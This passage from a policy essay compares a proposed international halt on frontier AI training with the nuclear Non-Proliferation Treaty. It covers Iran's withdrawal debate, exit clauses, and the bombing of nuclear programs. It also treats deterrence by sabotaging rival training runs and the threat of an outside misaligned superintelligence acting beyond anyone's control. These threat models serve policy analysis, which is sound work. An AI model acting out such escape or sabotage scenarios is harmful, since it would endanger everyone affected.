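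Iran has responded by staying in the treaty while keeping inspectors away from those sites. Inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since the first attacks, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express. Iran still lets them into the Bushehr power plant, which they inspected in September. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran was legally obliged to grant access and asked it to do so immediately. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but that it was committed to resuming them when conditions allowed.

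On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran's alleged violations to the Security Council, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lawmakers seeking to leave the NPT then submitted a bill to parliament's leadership, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). One of them, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm.

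Another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would not leave, on instructions from more senior officials. According to Vetogate, an Egyptian news site, Ardestani thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal, or even debating one, could bring Iran further harm. This is a serious problem for any exit clause, because notice is supposed to give other states time to react, and a government that expects a hostile reaction has a reason to build the weapon secretly first.

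Support in Iran for leaving the treaty grew in November. On the 12th the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider withdrawal. Lawmakers were also debating a change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), although the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now. One senior lawmaker called withdrawal a national demand.

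On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said the bills were ready and parliament would pass one urgently if the country's top leaders decided to leave the NPT. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il also quoted the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying the treaty applied to Iran for as long as it was a member. Baghaei said the same day that Iran had not decided to leave, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

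In September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran's decision on leaving the NPT would depend on Washington's conduct. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) also reports the conditions he listed for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. He later said that Iran might leave the treaty if the attacks resumed. Iran seems to be using the threat as leverage, much as North Korea did before it got the Agreed Framework.

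Iran has a better legal argument for leaving than North Korea had, since the bombing of nuclear sites under safeguards is much closer to an "extraordinary event" than a military exercise is. It also has more to lose, because China buys most of its oil and both China and Russia have refused to recognize the UN sanctions that returned in September 2025. An open move toward a bomb would make that support harder to justify and might bring another attack. Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran was still a member of the treaty. Supporters of the NPT can count that in the treaty's favor, though fear of more bombing may explain it better than loyalty does.

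### The 2026 Review Conference

The same dispute dominated the NPT Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, cut the draft outcome from 13 pages to eight to find a text every member could accept. One paragraph stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks. Viet saw no consensus and never put the draft to the members.

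Other disputes might have prevented agreement on the text anyway. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) cites the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine and the nuclear powers' success in removing calls for disarmament talks. Late in the negotiations, Viet also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The members still could not agree, even though they were prepared to leave out any criticism of the one state that had announced its withdrawal.

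On the last day, the United States proposed keeping the section on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this too. The American delegate wondered aloud whether the conference had just lost its relevance, according to the United Nations record.

The NPT's review conferences had never before failed three times in a row. Only four of the eleven have agreed on a full final document, most recently in 2010. The treaty's obligations continue whether or not a conference reaches agreement. North Korea left between a successful conference in 2000 and a failed one in 2005, so conference results don't seem to reliably predict which states will leave.

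War in the Middle East does not always prevent agreement either. Chatham House notes that the 1985 conference succeeded four years after Israel destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, because the United States and the Soviet Union decided to cooperate on the treaty despite their rivalry. It considers the NPT's record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, but warns that repeated failures will make governments less willing to invest in the treaty.

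This kind of deadlock would harm an AI halt more than it harms the NPT. The NPT has banned the same things since 1970, so it can survive for years without new decisions. The governments running a halt would have to keep lowering its training thresholds as methods improved. If they could not agree for sixteen years, the rules would remain in force but would no longer prevent much.

Withdrawals from the NPT have been encouragingly rare. Over 56 years, its members have accumulated roughly 9,000 years of membership, with one announced withdrawal. A halt with 190 members would accumulate 5,700 years over three decades, so at the same rate there would be about an even chance that nobody left. But most NPT members have never wanted a bomb, so the average rate is a poor guide to the few that might. Iraq, Libya and probably Syria broke the treaty by working on weapons while they were members, and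 none of them left.

### Attempts to tighten Article X

Soon after North Korea left, Germany, France and other countries proposed that the Security Council consider every notice of withdrawal immediately, and that departing states remain responsible for earlier violations and give up nuclear technology they had obtained as members. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, suggested that the Council agree in advance that any state caught violating safeguards would have to keep accepting inspections if it left.

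The results have been modest. In 2009 the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. That right would have made little difference at Yongbyon, where the North Koreans had built the reactor themselves. An exporter would probably also struggle to take back a reactor that has been running for years from a government that wants to keep it.

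Many non-aligned countries opposed going further. They consider withdrawal a sovereign right and object to new duties for states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Amending the treaty would require approval from a majority of its members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's board. The amendment would still bind only the states that ratified it, so a government that might want to leave could decline to ratify. An AI halt would therefore need a strict exit clause from the beginning.

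### How MIRI's exit clause compares

| Agreement | Notice required | Duties of a state that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (in force since 2021) | Twelve months, or longer if the state is at war | Explain the extraordinary events |
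| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None, but the treaty ended for every member |
| MIRI's draft | Twelve months | Cooperate while the coalition removes its capacity to pursue ASI |

Of these clauses, only MIRI's deals with what a departing state would take with it. A state that left and then tried to build ASI would face the same penalties under MIRI's Article XII as any other outsider.

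Requiring a year's notice instead of three months' would help only if the coalition removed or disabled the chips early in that year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 80,000 H100s about a year, so a state that regained control of that many chips when it gave notice could finish the run before its withdrawal took effect. To finish within three months, it would need 320,000. The coalition also could not remove knowledge or copies of trained models, so a former member would start well ahead of a state that had never had an AI industry.

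By Ardestani's reasoning, the more a state has to give up when it leaves openly, the more attractive it becomes to stay a member and cheat. North Korea could leave the NPT in a day and keep everything, but a state that expected to lose its chips might prefer to hide some before giving notice. The clause would therefore depend on inspectors knowing where the chips were.

Small and medium-sized states might have little choice but to comply, unlike the United States and China. History suggests those two would observe the notice period and not much else. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Two days after it left, it broke ground on a site for missile interceptors in Alaska. In August 2019 it left a treaty with Russia banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles,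 after accusing Russia of violating it, and tested such a missile 16 days later. In both cases it had prepared for these steps while it was still a party to the treaty.

Under MIRI's clause, the United States would instead have to help foreign inspectors disable its own data centers. At 2025 prices, the AI chips owned by American companies would be worth more than $300 billion. The United States or China would also keep its veto on the Executive Council during its year of notice, so it could block measures against itself unless the final text suspended a departing member's vote.

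The founders could make the clause less dependent on goodwill by arranging the removal in advance. For example, they could require AI chips that stop working unless the coalition renews their permission every few weeks. A state that left would then lose most of its computing power without inspectors entering its data centers. But engineers would have to make these locks hard to remove, and chips sold before the halt would not have them. Washington and Beijing would also each have to let the other help decide whether its data centers could run.

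## Whether one outside state could be tolerated or stopped by force

A halt might not survive if even one outside state built ASI. The NPT has survived four nuclear-armed outsiders because deterrence has worked on all of them so far. North Korea's neighbors, for example, have lived with its bombs for twenty years, partly because Kim Jong Un knows that a nuclear attack would probably end his rule.

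### If a single ASI would be enough

The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares one ASI built outside the halt to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Its definition of ASI helps explain the comparison, since it includes any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The coalition would have to deter states from building ASI at all, because a misaligned ASI might act without anyone's permission, and punishing its builder afterward would be too late. Nuclear deterrence can focus on use, since a warhead does nothing until a leader decides to use it, and other states can threaten that leader. Deterring construction is harder because a government could build an ASI without wanting to hurt anybody if it thought its engineers had made it safe.

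The comparison is partly true by definition, however, since anything able to destroy humanity is at least as dangerous as a nuclear war. The disagreement is instead about how easily an outside state could build an AI with that ability, and how much warning others would get.

### If the danger grows gradually

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the research institute RAND, expects a good deal of warning. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come from many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for experiments and factories, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. The danger would be a series of smaller disasters, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid.

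If this is right, the coalition could treat an outside state roughly as the world treated India, restricting trade and punishing particular acts but otherwise tolerating its AI program. The smaller disasters might also persuade holdouts to join. But gradual progress would make it harder to agree on when to act, because each new AI model might seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, whereas India's 1974 nuclear explosion was unmistakable. An outside state's AI could also do great harm without being superintelligent. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries most about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological weapons, because threats of retaliation do little to stop them.

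Scher and colleagues think there could be very little warning, because once AIs can do AI research, they could improve each other and become far more capable than people within months or a few years. The doubling in pace that METR measured at Anthropic is some evidence for this, but it falls far short of such a leap. A coalition might start an unnecessary war if it wrongly expects a sudden leap, or have no chance to correct its mistake if it wrongly counts on gradual progress.

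An outside state that stayed well behind the frontier would be safer to tolerate. In today's race, a follower can improve for years without catching up because the leader improves too. Under a halt, the leader would stop improving, so any outsider that continued would eventually pass it. For example, at gains of 20 percent a year, a state with only 1,000 H100s would reach the danger point in the earlier example after 24 years. The coalition could safely ignore such a state for a decade or more, but perhaps not for thirty years.

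### Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons

Software is easy to copy, which helps the outside state. Bombing a plutonium plant stops it from producing more plutonium, but bombing a data center does not destroy a finished model if someone has saved a copy elsewhere. Easy copying would also help the coalition slightly, because a spy could steal a copy for experts to test how dangerous the model is.

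Large data centers are easy to see, which helps the coalition. They need a great deal of power and cooling, and they are hard to bury, whereas Iran was able to put a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

But seeing a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, and inspectors who got close enough to tell them apart would learn military and commercial secrets. A halt partly avoids this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. But without inspectors in the outside state, the coalition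 would still have to guess whether a data center was training a model or serving customers.

Chips wear out, which also helps the coalition. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so North Korea could keep most of its arsenal even if it never bought another foreign part. The coalition might be able to wait out an AI holdout that could not replace its chips. Waiting works less well once a state has trained a dangerous model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

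Civilian demand for AI is much greater than it ever was for warheads, which makes the coalition's task harder. Most countries gave up little by signing the NPT, since they could still have nuclear power. AI is useful to almost every business, so countries would give up more by banning better models, and companies would lobby against the ban for as long as it lasted. The coalition's firms would also lose more by refusing to sell chips than nuclear exporters lost by refusing to sell enrichment plants.

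As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips, an outside state would be easier to watch and to deprive of equipment than North Korea was. These two differences help the coalition, but it would lose most of this advantage if better methods cut the requirement to a few hundred chips.

### What bombing achieved in Iraq, Syria and Iran

If milder penalties failed to stop an outside state, the coalition could use force. States have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1942, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way.

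In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and France had supplied it for peaceful use. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

The raid stopped Iraq from making plutonium at Osiraq, though French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to use the reactor for weapons anyway. Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret program to enrich uranium, whose staff reportedly grew from about 400 to 7,000. By the time the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. American aircraft missed some of the program's most important sites because the United States did not know about them, and UN inspectors found and dismantled much of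 it after the war. The raid may therefore have moved Iraq from a slow route to the bomb to a faster one.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 went better. Syria was building the reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet switched it on. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb it. He thought the mission would be easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe political backlash. Few leaders condemned Israel after its attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins and does not seem to have tried again before its civil war began in 2011.

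Iran was a much harder target because it had many sites and its own experts. In June 2025, a twelve-day campaign by Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant in 2025 but had not let inspectors in by November 2026.

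American estimates in 2025 of how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Outsiders can't check these estimates because Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The highly enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA can no longer establish how much remains or where it is, as EconoTimes reported in *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

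The strikes of 2026 may have added to the delay, but they did not bring the inspectors back. In November the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The attacks also strengthened the Iranian politicians who want to leave the NPT. A coalition that bombed an outside state's data centers could likewise destroy a lot of equipment but lose track of the chips that survived.

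### Attacks that governments decided against

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program. Fuhrmann's list of options includes sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and using small nuclear weapons. American officials decided that the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

That decision had drawbacks, because China's bomb led to India's, which led to Pakistan's. But the United States avoided a war with China, and less than eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing. MIRI now wants the United States and China to lead a halt together. An attack in 1963 might have ruled out such cooperation for generations.

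India came closer to attacking Pakistan. In 1982 and 1984, Indira Gandhi considered a joint raid with Israel on the enrichment plant at Kahuta, and once approved the plan before calling it off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv considered a raid again in 1986 and 1987. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on India's nuclear sites in turn. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January. Pakistan went on to build a bomb, but Fuhrmann thinks a raid might well have started a war.

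### When states attack and whether it works

After Israel bombed Syria, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to collect every case since 1941 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They included plans that governments abandoned, because actual attacks are rare and alone would show little about why governments consider them. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) uses the cases up to 2000 to test which circumstances made states more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking.

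Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear program if the two had fought before, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Fox and colleagues reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for past fighting, but they did not test whether it held under other methods of analysis.

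Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to deter states. This is hard to reconcile with the decisions about China and Pakistan, where leaders gave those reasons for holding back. One explanation is that a severe threat leads a government to plan an attack, but whether it attacks depends on the harm it expects to suffer in response. A study that counts plans together with attacks would mostly measure the effect of the threat.

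Their other study examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because bombers missed or planners did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target country was close to a bomb, when they were also hardest to justify under international law.

Sobek, Foster and Robison find that a state's rivals become more likely to use force as its nuclear program gets closer to producing a weapon. If AI followed the same pattern, the coalition would tend to act late, after the outside state had spread out its chips and copied its models.

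In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran was unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Their forecast was wrong, but their reasoning holds up better, because Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, before the June 2025 campaign. Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted that Iran's scattered sites and its own experts would limit what bombing could do.

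These findings are a problem for a halt because the coalition would be much slower to use force against a friendly democracy than against a dictatorship, even though an ASI built by either would be equally dangerous. All the countries without nuclear weapons that suffered such attacks were non-democracies, and states almost never consider bombing their friends. The size of the target probably matters too. *Unfair Fights*, a study of nuclear programs and preventive conflict, finds that the risk of conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. The coalition might therefore bomb a small authoritarian outsider but only protest if the outsider were India.

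A modest delay would not be enough either. Suppose each successful attack set an outside state back three years. Holding it off for thirty years would take ten successful attacks, and if each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 35 percent.

Attacks on data centers might work better than this, because the target could not easily rebuild. After the 1981 raid, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program again, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as one of the raid's benefits. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could prevent the outsider from replacing the ones it destroyed, so force would work mainly by depleting the outsider's stock. That advantage would disappear if the outsider could make its own chips or needed only a few.

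### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

None of the targets of these attacks could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and if the United States and China led the coalition, any of the other seven could hold out. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have already shown that they will stay outside a treaty when they think their security requires it.

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

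A coalition that feared extinction should care a great deal about even one holdout. If attacking a nuclear-armed holdout carried a 10 percent chance of retaliation that killed 20 million people, the expected loss would be 2 million lives. A 1 in 4,000 chance of an ASI killing all 8 billion people would carry the same expected loss. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and that is 400 times as high. Yudkowsky similarly argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

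This reasoning is less persuasive than it looks. If a risk of 1 in 4,000 justified an attack, almost any large data center in an outside state would qualify, including harmless ones. The calculation also assumes that the attack would work and that the war would stop after one round of retaliation. The people killed might not be citizens of the countries that decided to attack. South Korea, for example, would probably object to any strike on the North, whatever the United States and China had agreed.

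The holdout's leaders could guess all this and conclude that the coalition was bluffing, especially if they did not believe that ASI was dangerous. The coalition would then have to choose between backing down and starting a war that neither side wanted.

Nuclear weapons protect a state less well against smaller attacks. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit airfields deep inside Russia. Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that there must be some threshold below which a limited or deniable attack would not provoke nuclear retaliation, but nobody knows in advance where it is. A holdout could try to lower that threshold by announcing clear red lines or building its data centers near cities.

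Secret sabotage would be the safest way to test whether force could stop an outside state, though it may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A similar attack on AI chips would do more lasting damage if the coalition had cut off the supply of new chips.

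Against most nuclear-armed holdouts, then, the coalition would have to rely mainly on withholding chips and offering something in return for restraint. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. This combination might be enough for Pakistan or North Korea, which could not make advanced chips themselves. It would be much less reliable with India if India had built its own chip industry.

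### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain even the strongest states. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, set out such a plan with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

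Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state in two ways. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and since the rival would know this, it should not start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already roughly in this position, without having negotiated anything.

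A state trying to stop the project would begin with the least violent methods. Its spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly sabotage the training, which is hard to detect because large training runs often go wrong. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data center's power or cooling, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

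To keep attacks on data centers from escalating into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance what steps they would take, and to build large data centers far from cities. They also want inspections so that nobody attacks a site that is only serving customers. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because they expect states would break it without a threat of force. MIRI's draft addresses this objection by allowing force.

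Mazarr and colleagues at RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not believable. They also argue that intelligence about the other side's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold would show when to attack. They warn that each government would watch the other anxiously and might attack by mistake, and that a state might race to finish before its rivals could react.

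Mazarr adds that the Cold War comparison is backward. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

That last criticism seems right. The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker, because a saboteur would need to stop only the largest training runs, which take place at a few sites. It is weaker still for a small outside state with one or two large data centers.

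A halt would also make the threshold for using force clearer, because governments would know that a training run above 10^24 FLOP was forbidden. They would not have to decide in a crisis how much AI progress was too much. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly distinguishes attacking a rival out of fear from enforcing a standard that everyone knew beforehand. An outside state would not have accepted the standard, but it would know what might provoke an attack.

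Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each protect its own by hiding, hardening and spreading out its data centers. This might make a war between them less likely, but it would work poorly with a halt, which requires governments to gather their chips in a few places where inspectors can watch them.

### Sabotage among many capable states

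MAIM would be harder to maintain if twenty states could build dangerous AI instead of two or three. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project could expect sabotage if "any" rival thought it too risky. With more rivals, a state would be more likely to face at least one willing to act, which should strengthen the threat. But each rival might also wait for another to take the risk.

The risk of a mistaken attack would also grow with the number of states. Two states form only one pair that could fight, but twenty form 190. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance a year of a mistaken attack, independently of the others, two states would have a 97 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one, and twenty states would have about a 0.3 percent chance. This overstates the risk, since most pairs of countries are not enemies. If only one pair in ten were hostile, the twenty states' chance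 would rise to 57 percent, which is still poor for a system meant to keep the peace.

A coalition could reduce the number of hostile pairs by acting as a single enforcer. It would face twenty outside states separately, and those states would have less reason to attack each other. This would be close to MIRI's plan, with the threat of sabotage as one of the penalties.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage, works only if the states with dangerous AI are rational. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states" rather than rely on deterring them. They also write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades".

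The main weakness of relying on sabotage for thirty years is that it depends on the targets being large, vulnerable data centers. If methods improved by 20 percent a year, 340 H100s might be enough for an outside state's AI project by the end of that period. They would fit in one room and use about as much power as 400 American homes. A state could hide several such rooms, and its rivals would have to find them before they could sabotage them.
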